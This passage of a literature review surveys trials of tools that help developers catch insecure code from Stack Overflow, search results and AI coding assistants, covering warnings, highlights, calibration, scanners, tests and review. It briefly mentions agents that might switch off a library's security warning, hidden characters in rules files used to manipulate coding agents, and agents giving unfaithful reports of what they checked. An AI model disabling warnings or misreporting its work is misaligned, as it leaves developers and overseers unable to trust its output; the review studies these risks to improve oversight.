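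The researchers then re-ranked the search results, moving down pages whose top answer was insecure and moving up pages with a complete secure example, including steps that many answers leave out, such as generating a random key. In a second experiment, 118 GitHub users did three encryption tasks with the re-ranked search and 100 did them with ordinary Google results. The screen did not show which version they had.

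Overall, people with and without the new ranking wrote about equally secure code (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.55), although the abstract reports that people who used the new ranking wrote more secure and more functional code. The security benefit appeared only among people who searched more than the median. With the new ranking, these people averaged about 1.9 secure solutions out of three, compared with about 1.6 for everyone else.

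This pattern is plausible because people who hardly search can't gain much from a better search engine. Participants chose how much to search, so frequent searchers may have been more careful. But frequent searchers with ordinary Google results did no better than infrequent ones.

By one estimate, though, the odds that a solution worked were about 40% lower with the new ranking. Nineteen people with the new ranking got only one task working, compared with 9 in the control group, and those 19 had searched unusually little. They may have rushed the study, as the researchers suggest, or given up when the secure pages at the top didn't solve their problem.

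### Warnings from the library itself

The third intervention appears only when the code runs. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) modified PyCrypto, a Python encryption library, to print a warning whenever a program used a weak method. The warning included the file and line, a description of the risk, a secure line of code to use instead, and instructions for switching the warning off.

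Python developers, recruited mostly through GitHub, did two encryption tasks, and the analysis covered the 53 who finished properly. The instructions described users whose devices might be confiscated and hacked. Even so, in the group with the ordinary library, 22 solutions contained a flaw that would have triggered the warning, and only one of them ended up secure. In the group whose library showed the warning, 11 solutions triggered it and 8 of those ended up secure (p < 0.01).

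The abstract gives this as 73% of the participants who received the advice, but the figure is 8 of 11 solutions. Another five people left the study after seeing a warning. Counting each of them as one unfixed solution lowers the rate to 50%, still far above one in 22. Dropout was also higher in the group with the modified library (90 of 115, against 34 of 62), mostly before any warning appeared, so the people who finished in each group may not be comparable.

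About 86% of the solutions worked with the modified library and 90% with the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The warning appeared in only half of the insecure cases in its group because the researchers had not covered some mistakes, such as using a non-random starting value for the encryption.

### Fixes in the editor

*A Stitch in Time* (Nguyen, Wermke and colleagues, 2017) presents FixDroid, an add-on for Google's Android editor that works like a spellchecker. It checks for 13 common security mistakes, puts a warning icon beside the affected line and, for some mistakes, corrects the code when the developer clicks.

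In the first three sessions, an early version of the tool only highlighted insecure code, and none of the three developers noticed. After the researchers added an icon, all nine people in a pilot study saw it. All nine read the warning messages, but eight still wrote insecure encryption code. The tool had one-click fixes for the other two tasks but not for encryption, so the researchers added one.

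The main trial compared the full tool with a silent version that only recorded what people did. The 39 participants, most of them students, connected to a server, queried a database and encrypted text. On the connection and encryption tasks, the share of secure solutions was more than twice as high with the full tool. The tool made little difference on the database task, although a fix was available there too. Across all three tasks, the odds of a secure solution were about 20 times as high with the full tool, but the confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 158, so the trial shows that the tool helped but not by how much. There was no significant difference in how often the code worked.

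Some of these fixes are very small. The fix for an insecure connection changes `http` to `https`, so a developer can accept it without learning anything about encryption.

### Why these did more than comments

Warnings in Stack Overflow comments did not appear to deter copying. The interventions above differ from those warnings in when they offer help and how much work it takes to act on it.

| Intervention | When it appears | What it offers | Effect on security | Effect on working code |
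|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on Stack Overflow | On the page, then again on copying | Links to similar answers | Better, mainly on two of five tasks | None detected |
| Re-ranked search | Before the developer opens a page | Secure pages near the top | Better only for frequent searchers | Possibly worse overall |
| Library warning | When the code runs | A secure line to copy | 8 of 11 flawed solutions fixed, against 1 of 22 | None detected |
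| Editor fix | As the developer writes | A correction in one click | Better on two of three tasks | None detected |

Comments often appear years after developers have copied the code, but the library warning appears just when they have seen the code work and would otherwise move on.

Offering replacement code with the warning also matters. The clearest case is the FixDroid pilot, where people who read a warning but were offered no fix mostly left their code insecure. Comparing the pilot with the main trial is only suggestive, because the participants were different and other things may have changed.

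Offering a replacement isn't enough if using it takes too much work. On the modified Stack Overflow, people followed the suggested links only 22 times, accounting for 10% of their visits to secure posts. Each link led to another page with more code to read and adapt. FixDroid instead changed the line in place, and about two thirds of the people who had the full tool and finished the survey said they had used a fix.

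None of the trials tested these features separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes. A trial of the library warning with and without its secure line of code would help.

### Better judgement or better steering?

The labels on Stack Overflow seem to have widened the gap between how often people accepted sound code and how often they accepted flawed code, at least on the three tasks where nobody pasted insecure code. On those tasks, the warned group still used 45% to 72% of the secure snippets they copied, so the labels did not simply discourage copying.

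But the neural network was judging the code, and people were following its labels. A developer who always obeys a label gets a discrimination score that depends entirely on the tool:

$$\text{Discrimination} = 1 - \text{share of flawed code marked safe} - \text{share of sound code marked unsafe}$$

If the tool wrongly marks 10% of flawed snippets as safe and 5% of sound ones as unsafe, the developer scores 85 points without knowing anything about security, but she also repeats all of the tool's mistakes. In the Stack Overflow trial, four people wrote insecure code because they copied snippets the network had wrongly marked as secure. The researchers had thought this extremely unlikely because the network was very accurate on average, but a single wrong label on a popular page can mislead everyone who visits it. Other participants combined parts of two correctly marked snippets into insecure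 code, which no label on either page could have prevented.

The re-ranked search is an even clearer example of steering. Insecure pages made up 17% of the classified results that its users saw, but about 33% of their clicks. With ordinary Google results, the figures were 69% and about 84%. Neither group favoured secure pages, and the new ranking helped because it showed users fewer insecure ones. This fits Prediction 4, that code is about as secure as its source.

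The library trial provides slightly more evidence of judgement. People fixed eight solutions, but used the suggested code unchanged in only three. In the other five, they chose a different encryption mode that the researchers also counted as secure, so they had at least understood what was wrong.

No trial removed the tool afterwards to test whether people had learned to recognise the flaws. Nguyen and colleagues present FixDroid as a way to teach secure coding, but leave testing whether users improve over time to future work.

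Only Gorski and colleagues report whether participants believed their own code was secure. On the encryption task, everyone who saw the warning correctly judged whether their solution was secure, compared with 66% of the control group in cases where the warning would have applied. But on the key task, 73% of judgements were correct in the group with the modified library, compared with all of them in the control group. The numbers are too small to show that warnings reduce overconfidence.

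### Do the tools work outside a trial?

In three of the four trials, participants worked on their own computers, but on tasks the researchers had set. There is little sign that developers took up the tools in ordinary work. FixDroid had just over 500 downloads by August 2017, and 409 people downloaded it as study participants. The researchers had emailed 210,854 Android developers, and 16 of them completed the study.

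The other interventions depend on someone else adopting them. The researchers tested the new labels and rankings on their own modified versions of Stack Overflow and Google, but only the two companies could introduce them for everyone. Library warnings have the advantage of reaching developers through ordinary updates, but PyCrypto's last update was in June 2014, four years before the trial. *Listen to Developers* (2020), which set out to improve the library warnings, notes that earlier designs were based on research about ordinary computer users and on the opinions of security experts, without asking developers.

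The best evidence from everyday use comes from GitHub, which began showing developers security alerts in 2017 and later added security updates and code scanning. *The Effectiveness of Security Interventions on GitHub* (2023) analysed the full history of more than 50,000 projects and found that all three features significantly improved security, though the size of the effect varied greatly. The study compared projects over time, so other changes in the same years could have contributed. It still shows that security messages can change what developers do outside an experiment.

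Safe replacements also go out of date. FixDroid's fix for a weak password-based key was to repeat the calculation 1,000 times. A year later, Gorski and colleagues scored anything below 10,000 repetitions as insecure, so that fix would have failed their test.

### What this predicts for AI assistants

The library warning and the editor fix should carry over most directly to AI suggestions, because they check the code itself, regardless of its source. The labels on Stack Overflow would have to become warnings beside the suggestion, shown before the developer accepts it, because she doesn't visit a page to copy the code.

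When an agent runs the code and reads the output, the library's warning may reach the agent but never the developer. The agent might then make the suggested correction, or it might follow the instructions for switching the warning off, as one of the human participants tried to do.

The closest equivalent of re-ranking search results is an assistant that offers the secure version first. If the findings on search apply to assistants, this would help people who take most of their code from the assistant and do little for those who seldom use it, and nobody would get better at spotting flaws. The secure version may also be less likely to work, and a developer whose secure suggestion fails can ask for a simpler one, as the student who could not load bcrypt did.

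These trials also narrow prediction 2, that signs of popularity or authority influence developers more than warnings do. The prediction fits warnings left in comments beneath an answer, but a specific warning that appears at the right moment with an easy correction can change what most people do. Popularity signals can also be combined with security. When Fischer and colleagues pushed insecure pages down the search results and ranked the secure ones by votes, the order scored 0.86 for security, where 1 is ideal, compared with 0.89 for their more elaborate ranking and 0.45 for Google's own order.

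All four interventions mainly addressed mistakes that a tool can recognise from a few lines of code, such as a weak cipher or an empty check. They will probably help less with the flaws that agents leave most often, which seldom follow a fixed pattern.

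## Trials of interface changes in AI assistants

The company that makes an AI assistant can put a warning, a highlight or a question beside suggested code before the developer accepts it, whereas a warning on Stack Overflow could appear only after a reader noticed the flaw. Most trials of these changes used ordinary bugs instead of vulnerabilities, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to security.

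### Warnings about an insecure suggestion

In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (2025), Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task under four conditions. In three of them, the developers used an assistant that resembled ChatGPT but suggested MD5, the outdated hash function that some freelancers in the 2019 password study had copied from the web. The interventions were security prompts, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and the password-storage guidelines from OWASP and NIST.

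The interventions made developers more aware of security, but those developers did not always write secure code. Of the developers notified that the AI's recommendation was insecure, 32% still accepted a weak implementation. If the four groups were equal in size and only one received the notice, that is 6 of 19 people, and the true rate could be from about 15% to 54%.

The developers who accepted the weak code thought it was secure, and many were confident about it. This may be because MD5 turns a password into 32 meaningless characters, so a developer who checks the database finds nothing readable. The app developer who recorded his own network traffic made a similar mistake when he took unreadable data as a sign that his connection was secure.

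About two thirds of the warned developers did not accept the weak code, which counts somewhat against prediction 2, that popularity and authority influence developers more than warnings do. In the study by Oh and colleagues, developers who received no warning accepted planted flaws far more often, though the two studies had different participants and tasks.

The trial can't show whether warnings improved developers' judgement, because the researchers had set the assistant up to suggest weak code. They also knew when to warn because they had planted the flaw. A real assistant would need a scanner or another model to decide when to warn, and that check would sometimes be wrong.

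In an online experiment by Yardim and colleagues with 80 freelancers, those asked to store passwords securely wrote significantly more secure code, and telling them to use AI as well did not weaken the effect. A trial of a new warning should therefore include a group that gets only a request for secure code, to show whether the warning improves security more than the request does.

### Highlighting the parts that may be wrong

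When a warning covers a whole suggestion, the developer still has to find the flaw. Highlights can mark particular words, as a spellchecker does, but the tool has to identify which words need attention.

A language model writes code one token (a word, a symbol or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next token. The simplest design highlights the tokens that had a low probability. But a low probability often means only that there were several good choices. A model naming a new variable might reasonably pick `total`, `count` or `result`, so none of them will have a high probability. A mistake may well have a high probability if it appears in thousands of programs.

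Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared this design with one that highlights the tokens a programmer would probably change. They asked nine programmers to repair faulty completions from Codex, with six repairing each one, and highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. The two designs highlighted almost the same amount of text, 205 characters for unlikely tokens and 203 for likely edits.

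In the main trial, 30 other Python programmers at a large technology company did three short tasks, with up to ten minutes for each. They started each one from a Codex completion that contained errors. Each person did one task without highlights, one with unlikely tokens highlighted and one with likely edits highlighted.

One task was to convert a number to base 7. The completion was nearly right but added an extra 0 to every answer. The likely-edit design highlighted only that 0, while the unlikely-token design highlighted correct words such as `if`, `else` and `return`.

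| Average per task | No highlights | Unlikely tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken (limit of 10) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Participants worked significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with unlikely tokens highlighted (p = 0.003). They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference was less certain (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed could easily be due to chance (p = 0.145). Participants typed significantly less with likely edits highlighted than with no highlights. The time limit may have hidden part of the benefit, because 70% of participants ran out of time in each of the other two conditions, compared with 44% with likely edits highlighted.

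People's edits to the code provide clearer evidence. Without highlights, they kept 54% of the tokens that the likely-edit design would have marked, and with highlights they kept 35%. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests they kept about 87% of the other tokens either way. If we treat the marked tokens as flawed and the rest as sound, which is only approximately true, discrimination (the difference between the two rates) rose from about 33 points to 52.

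Highlighting unlikely tokens hardly changed how often people kept them. They kept 74% of those tokens when the tool highlighted them and 77% when it didn't. One participant said of the highlights, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

The researchers built the likely-edit design from people's corrections to the same completions, which a real product would not have. The trial therefore shows that highlights help when they point to real mistakes, but not that a tool could find the mistakes in new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training such a tool on records of programmers' everyday edits.

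Training a tool that marks suspect code on programmers' edits would probably work badly for security. Programmers mostly fix code that fails, so the tool would learn to mark that kind of code. Hardly anyone corrects an empty TrustManager, because it works, so the tool would leave it unmarked. A tool that marks unlikely tokens would probably miss it too, because the same few lines have appeared online so often. Training on recorded security fixes might help, though there are far fewer of those.

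Highlights could also discourage people from looking elsewhere. In the base 7 task, deleting the highlighted 0 was enough to pass the tests, but the program still failed in one unusual case. Three of the nine people with likely-edit highlights submitted that version, compared with two of the eleven without highlights. The three also submitted it sooner, after an average of 6.8 minutes versus 7.5 for the other two. With so few people, this is little more than a reason to check for the problem in a larger trial.

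The completions date from 2022, and one of them used keywords that do not exist in Python. Current models make far fewer errors of that kind. To be useful now, highlights would have to mark mistakes that don't stop the program from running, which are much harder to find.

### How well models judge their own code

An assistant could also show how confident the model is in a whole suggestion. This would be useful if the confidence was well calibrated, so that about 80% of the suggestions with 80% confidence turned out to be correct. Researchers often measure the mismatch by sorting suggestions into groups with similar confidence and averaging the gaps:

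$$\text{Expected calibration error} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_g - \text{average confidence}_g\bigr|$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of suggestions in group $g$ and $N$ is the total. If a model gives 100 suggestions a confidence of 90% and 60 of them are correct, the error is 0.30.

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) found errors between 0.09 and 0.73 when models completed lines, wrote functions and repaired code. It concluded that the models' own probabilities poorly predicted whether the code was correct. The researchers also tried asking models to reflect on their answers, and adjusting the confidence scores using code already known to be right or wrong. The models are more than two years old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

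Good calibration would not be enough, however. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every suggestion 60% confidence has zero calibration error but no resolution, in Lee and See's sense.

The study also counted code as correct if it matched a reference solution or passed tests. An empty TrustManager would usually pass tests, so a model perfectly calibrated to that standard should be confident in it. Confidence that code is secure therefore needs to be measured separately. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested often found the flaws in their own code when asked, but they reviewed only flawed code, so the result doesn't show how often they would wrongly flag sound code.

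Developers might not make much use of a percentage score. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed participants a design with a single score for the whole suggestion, and most reacted badly. One said of 90 and 80 percent, "I don't feel too much difference to me". Participants preferred shaded words to exact probabilities and wanted to know why the tool had marked something.

In the survey for *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, respondents' confidence in evaluating AI code was unrelated to the number of different checks they reported (r = 0.05). That confidence was more closely related to their confidence in the tool (r = 0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (r = 0.30). An interface that makes developers more confident in their judgement may therefore not make them check more.

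### Showing what the code does as it runs

Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, tried to make AI-generated code easier to check instead of telling people where to look. They built a Python editor that shows the values of variables beside each line and updates them with every edit. Eight people, mostly students, used this editor, and nine others used a version without the live values, so they had to run the code and add print statements to see them.

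Every participant got the same five AI suggestions for each of two tasks. The first task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair in a tie, and none of the suggestions was fully correct. The second was to calculate statistics about dogs with pandas, a data-analysis library, and two of the suggestions were correct.

All six failures occurred in the group without live values. On the letter task, three people submitted wrong code without noticing, which Ferdowsi and colleagues count as over-reliance. On the dog task, three ran out of time before working out which suggestions were right, which the researchers count as under-reliance. This definition of under-reliance is looser than rejecting sound code, since someone still checking hasn't rejected anything.

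According to the abstract, live values can reduce both problems, but the difference was not significant on either task (p = 0.206 for each). The result looks stronger when counted by person instead of by task, since five of the nine people without live values failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had them (p ≈ 0.03). But this comparison combines two different kinds of failure, and regrouping the results of a small study afterwards makes it easy to find an apparent effect.

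The recordings make the benefit more believable. Five of the eight people with live values found the flaw in the letter task when they saw two pairs with the same count partway through the program. In the other group, one of the people who missed it had relied on an incorrect comment in the code that ties were resolved alphabetically.

Live values did not clearly slow people down. The median time with them was 35 seconds shorter on the dog task and nearly four minutes longer on the letter task, and both differences could be due to chance. People with live values spent some of the extra time on the letter task trying to fix flaws that the other group had missed. On the dog task, people with live values reported less mental effort and much less frustration.

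The groups did not differ significantly in confidence. On the letter task, people with live values were slightly less sure that their code would work on new inputs (their median answer was "neutral", against "agree" for people without them). If that difference is real, people without live values were more confident despite having less reason to be.

A live display could reveal some security flaws. A developer about to store a password in plain text would see the password beside the line that saves it. But an MD5 hash would look fine, and so would an empty certificate check unless someone ran it with a bad certificate. Ferdowsi and colleagues suggest using AI to write test inputs for the display. To catch security flaws, those inputs would have to include ones an attacker would try.

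People with live values also spent less time looking at the list of suggestions, 14% of the dog task versus 30% for people without them (p = 0.02). Saving time this way is sensible when a bug shows up in the values, but riskier when the flaw is visible only in the code.

### Making people think before they accept

Some designs deliberately slow people down with cognitive forcing functions, psychologists' term for steps that interrupt quick judgements. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to consider an alternative diagnosis before settling on the obvious one.

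The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which did not involve code. It compared three forcing steps with two kinds of explanation and a group that had no AI, using 199 people. The forcing steps reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it, while the explanations did not reduce it. People disliked one forcing step, which made them decide before they saw the AI's recommendation.

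*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) reports a less encouraging result. Having people write their own response before they saw the AI's did not protect them from its errors, and they relied on the AI more when this step was absent. The researchers think that people found the step tiring and took the easier option once it was gone. Developers might likewise justify some suggestions carefully and then accept many more without reading them.

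Asking developers to write their own answer before they see the AI's also works poorly for programming, because a developer who has already written the function no longer needs the suggestion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes steps that take less effort, such as asking a reviewer to name the failure she expects before she sees the test results, or to give an evidence-based reason before she accepts a high-risk change. It also warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text to get past the question, and it argues against adding the same friction everywhere.

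A simple calculation supports that argument. Suppose again that one suggestion in 20 has a vulnerability that takes somebody ten hours to repair. A question that takes one minute to answer and stops a fifth of these vulnerabilities is worth asking, because it saves an average of six minutes of repair per suggestion. But the developer who answers it may not be the person who would have to make the repair, so she has a reason to rush. Asking only about code that handles passwords, certificates or outside input would take much less of her time and might catch nearly as many vulnerabilities.

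The recommendation from the 2024 experiment is to ask people to think only when the AI does not show high confidence. For insecure code, this could remove the question where it is most needed, because a model may be very confident in a common mistake. It is probably better to decide when to ask based on what the code does.

There seems to be room for an interface step that gets people to read AI code. In a survey of 116 people for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI code before running it. Those who read more carefully were less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (a rank correlation of −0.68) and less often accepted code that later proved to have a bug (−0.53). These are self-reports, and careful readers may also be better programmers. About 87% preferred a tool that works with them to one that does everything for them, so they might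 tolerate a few interruptions.

### Comparing the changes

The table compares each change's effect on flawed suggestions with its effect on sound ones. It includes Kim and colleagues' trial of source links because that trial measured both effects, although it used factual questions rather than code.

| Change | Flawed suggestions | Sound suggestions | Confidence measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of an insecure suggestion | 32% of those notified accepted weak code | Not tested | Yes; often high among those who accepted it |
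| Highlights on unlikely tokens | No sign of better detection | Little change | No |
| Highlights on likely edits | Kept 35% of marked tokens, against 54% without | Kept about 87% of other tokens either way | No |
| Live values | 0 of 8 people submitted wrong code unknowingly, against 3 of 9 | 0 of 8 ran out of time while checking, against 3 of 9 | Yes; no significant difference |
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer (not code) | Less over-reliance in one experiment, no protection in another | Unclear | Unclear |
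| Links to sources (factual questions) | 68% agreed with wrong answers, against 78% | 73% agreed with right answers, against 67% | Yes; it rose, even for wrong answers |

Highlighting code likely to be edited and providing links both widened the gap between how people treated sound and flawed suggestions, but neither trial involved vulnerabilities. The password trial did, but it offered no sound alternative. The coding trials were also small, though Vasconcelos and colleagues got more data from their 30 participants by having each one try all three versions.

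A trial of security warnings could have the assistant suggest bcrypt in some tasks and MD5 in others, while a scanner with a known error rate determines when warnings appear. Each developer would work with and without the warnings and rate the security of the code after each task. This would show whether developers heed the scanner's correct warnings and reject its false alarms.

None of these coding trials tested an agent that edits many files at once. The designs depend on the developer looking at each suggestion. An agent's change might contain dozens of highlights and several questions, and a developer who approved the whole change without opening the files would see none of the highlights.

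## Trials of workflow changes: prompts, scanners, tests and review

Besides changing the interface, a team can add steps between the suggestion and the release, some of which run even if nobody is paying attention.

A workflow change can make code safer, make developers' beliefs about its safety more accurate, or improve one while worsening the other. Suppose 60% of a team's programs are secure and the team believes 70% are, so it is overconfident by 10 points. A new scanner raises the secure share to 75%, but the team now believes 95% are secure. The programs are safer, and the team's overconfidence has doubled to 20 points.

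| Step | Catches best | Tends to miss | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security instructions | Settings that every program of that type needs | Protections specific to one program | Whoever writes the prompt or project file |
| Review by the same model | Well-known mistakes | Steps that nobody asked for | The model, then whoever reads its review |
| Scanner | Known bad patterns | Missing steps, which leave no bad line to flag | Whoever receives the alert, person or model |
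| Tests agreed first | Misunderstandings about what the code should do | Behaviour that nobody thought to test | The developer, who must know the right answer |
| Human review | Unsafe requests and exposed private data | Anything the reviewer doesn't read or recognise | A colleague |
| Machine-checked proof | Every violation of the proved property | Everything outside that property | Whoever chooses the property |

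Most of the measurements come from benchmarks and small experiments, with very few from teams at work.

### Asking for security

In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, two agents, Claude Code and Codex, each built 100 small web applications twice. The second prompt was the same as the first plus a paragraph of security requirements, such as salted password hashes and no secrets in the code. Scanners reported about a third fewer problems per application with the added paragraph, and the two agents improved about equally.

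Most of the improvement came from settings that every web application needs, such as security headers. High-severity problems in the applications' own code also fell, from 103 to 54. But the applications used about six outside packages each instead of three, and high-severity warnings about known flaws in those packages rose from 198 to 344.

The agents treated the requirements as features to build. In 38 comparable pairs of applications that didn't need user accounts, 36 of the applications built with the security paragraph in the prompt included a login or session package, compared with 17 of those built without it.

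Three packages accounted for all the warnings that came only from newly added packages. One was `bcrypt`, which hashes passwords and whose installation tools had known flaws. Of the 79 applications that needed the features these packages provide, 12 used only alternatives such as `bcryptjs`, which does the same job without those tools, and had no high-severity package warnings. The other 67 averaged 5.1. The agents chose the packages themselves, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but naming a package in the prompt would be easy to try.

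These are scanner warnings, which nobody confirmed by attacking the applications. The paragraph also told the agents to let users reach only their own data, and scanners are poor at checking that.

Security instructions have helped less in other settings. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested five models on 50 coding prompts, with and without an instruction to follow good security practice. The instruction reduced the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%, a difference of ten programs out of 250, and memory errors hardly changed. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old.

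*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested agents on 186 feature requests in existing open-source projects. Only 11.8% of the strongest agent's solutions were secure, and hints about the likely vulnerability did not solve the problem, according to the summary in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*. That paper suggests that a security paragraph in the prompt works best when an agent starts a project from scratch and chooses the default settings, which are already set in an existing project. Stronger models may also respond better, since a reminder helped most of those Wu and colleagues retested.

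Teams can put standing instructions in a project file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the agent reads in every session. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 such files that found security content in only 14.8%. The agent may also not follow a rule in one of these files, whereas a permission setting can block the action.

A harmless-looking rule can make agents' code less secure. When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow a project's existing conventions, insecure code nearby had a stronger effect on what the agents wrote. Attackers have also used hidden characters in rules files to manipulate the code that agents write. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends reviewing these files like source code and retesting security-critical tasks whenever the model changes.

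### Asking the model to review its own code

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, tested three models on three sets of Python tasks. In one condition, the model reviewed and rewrote its own program, without a scanner, until it found no more problems.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models, self-review raised the share of programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 63.5% on one set of tasks, but hardly changed it on the other two. The first set included only tasks whose solutions had triggered scanner alerts, so its flaws were mostly well-known patterns. With Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, self-review lowered the share on the same tasks from 34.7% to 25.6%, because the rewriting broke many programs. Self-review also made DeepSeek write up to 18 times as much text.

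The follow-up request that Mousavi and colleagues tested also fixed wrong settings far more often than missing checks. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4o often added new vulnerabilities to safe code while trying to fix its own mistakes.

Newer models are much better at finding flaws when that is their main task. Fortune's *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found serious vulnerabilities in open-source software that had gone unnoticed for decades. In December, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examined logic bugs, where software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Automated tools rarely detect these bugs, and the simplest of four ways to find them with a model worked best. Both results come from Anthropic, which sells the models, and neither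 shows how often a developer's own assistant would catch its own mistakes during ordinary work.

A developer doesn't have to act on a flaw that the agent fixes before showing its code, but if the agent only reports that it checked, she has to decide whether to believe it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that this kind of oversight depends on accurate information about what the agent changed and checked.

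### Sending scanner alerts back to the model

Lunghi and colleagues also had a scanner check all the code written so far each time the model finished a line. If the scanner raised an alert, the system deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and let the model continue. If the same alert came back, the model started again from the beginning.

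On the tasks where self-review had helped DeepSeek, this method did about as well, raising the share of programs that both worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. It used only 1.7 times the normal amount of text. The share of programs judged secure rose by 23 points, but the share that worked fell by 14 points, which cancelled much of the gain.

On another set of tasks, between 62% and 87% of the working programs were insecure, and the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of the insecure ones. Many flaws are omissions, such as the missing ownership check in the profile feature in *From Preventive to Reactive*, so there is no bad line to flag.

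Alerts can also be wrong for the task. The third set required each web server to accept connections from outside its own machine so that the tests could reach it. The scanner flagged this setting as risky, and the models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. DeepSeek's share of working and secure programs fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. In a smaller example from *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, a model given scanner findings along with a programming question fixed the flaws and neglected the question.

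Clearing an alert also doesn't necessarily fix a flaw. On the tasks built around scanner alerts, giving the models the alerts significantly raised the share of working programs with no alerts in all 12 comparisons, but the separate security assessment found a significant gain in only two.

*SecReason* (2026) reports a much larger effect from checking the model's drafts while it reasons. The share of code that was both secure and working rose from below 15% to between 72.8% and 98.1%. But the test included only tasks on which the model had written vulnerable code without help, so the results had little room to get worse. The researchers had also calibrated the scanner's rules on a body of code, so a team with a general-purpose scanner would probably see a smaller gain.

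*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compares two common scanners with human review of 1,080 AI-written code samples. The human reviewers found 61% of the samples secure. Semgrep classified 60% as secure and CodeQL 80%, but Semgrep matched the human verdict on only 65% of samples and CodeQL on 61%. Labelling every sample secure would have matched as often as CodeQL did.

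The totals also show roughly how many flaws each scanner caught. Of every 100 samples, 39 were insecure. CodeQL flagged 20 samples and classified 61 of the 100 correctly, so about 10 of its alerts and 51 of its passes were correct. By the same reasoning, about 22 of Semgrep's 40 alerts were correct.

| Per 100 samples | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure samples flagged (of 39) | 22 | 10 |
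| Secure samples flagged (of 61) | 18 | 10 |

Both scanners flagged insecure code more often than secure code, so their alerts are somewhat informative. But about half of the alerts were false, and developers who notice this may start ignoring them.

### Agreeing on tests before choosing the code

A developer can also settle what the code should do before she sees any of it. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) introduces TiCoder, a tool that does this with small examples. Suppose she asks for a function that recognises lowercase words joined with an underscore. TiCoder has a model write several versions of the function and several tests, then runs every test on every version. It might ask her whether `aa_bb_cc` should match. If she says no, it discards the versions that accept it.

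TiCoder picks the test that splits the remaining versions most evenly:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{size of the smaller group}}{\text{size of the larger group}}$$

If two of five versions pass a test and three fail, the test scores 0.67. If one passes and four fail, it scores 0.25. If all five pass or all five fail, it scores zero, because the developer's answer would not help to choose between the versions.

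In the experiment, 15 programmers did three short tasks, each with a different version of the tool. Each task had five prewritten suggestions, four of them with bugs. Participants judged the suggestions correctly 40% of the time when they saw all five, and 84% of the time when they first answered pass-or-fail questions about two tests (p = 0.001). With the questions, they took no longer and reported less mental effort. Part of the gain came from the tests removing one or two bad suggestions before participants chose.

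When participants had to supply the expected output themselves, the figure was 64%, not significantly better than with no tests. One question asked for the smallest missing number in the list 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, agreed with it, but half of those who had to work it out said 3, which made the tool discard the correct code suggestion. Fakhoury and colleagues note that some people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it.

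The tasks did not involve security, but a test can catch a missing step that a scanner can't. A developer who has never heard of a TrustManager could still say that an app should refuse a server with an expired certificate. But if all five versions had an empty certificate check, they would all fail that test, so TiCoder's scoring would give it zero and rank it last. Shared flaws are a real possibility, as all 44 developers in the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues left out the same check. A security version of the tool would need to ask some questions because of the harm at stake, even if the answers don't help it choose between versions.

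### What human reviewers add

Unlike a scanner or a test written from the request, a reviewer can question the request itself, as the participant who caught the flaw in the profile feature did. A colleague may also know which data is private, something the agents in Wu et al.'s benchmark seldom worked out.

No published trial seems to have measured how many vulnerabilities reviewers remove from AI-written changes, but reviewers' judgements appear to vary a great deal. Lunghi and colleagues asked two engineers, with eight and seven years of experience, to judge the same 50 AI-written programs. One judged 30 programs secure, while the other judged 17 secure, and they agreed on only 33. In 15 of the 17 disagreements, the same engineer was more lenient. Both were assessing only security, and reviewers who also check whether a change works may be less consistent.

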